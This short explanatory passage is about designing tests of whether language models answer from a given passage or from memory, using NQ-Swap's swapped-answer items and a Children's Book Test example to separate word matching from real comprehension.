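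Tests with conflicting cues are useful because they separate two methods that usually give the same answer. *Accept or Repair* (2026) uses two such tests to see whether models follow a passage that contradicts what they may have learned in training. One of them, NQ-Swap, replaces the answer in the passage with another name of the same type. For instance, a passage about *Hamlet* might name Christopher Marlowe as the author. A model that answers "Marlowe" is using the passage, while the answer "Shakespeare" probably comes from memory.

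If a system's answers follow the altered passage, that is good evidence for the second premise, that answers come from the text. It is almost no evidence of global comprehension, because a system can find "Marlowe" by matching words in a single sentence. An item can separate matching from comprehension only if the nearest match is wrong. In the Children's Book Test item about Esther, for example, the words around the blank suggest Cropper, but the story supports Baxter.

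The tester also has to make clear whether the model should answer from the passage or from background knowledge. A person who reads a passage saying that Marlowe wrote *Hamlet* may understand it and still answer "Shakespeare", unless the question asks what the passage says.
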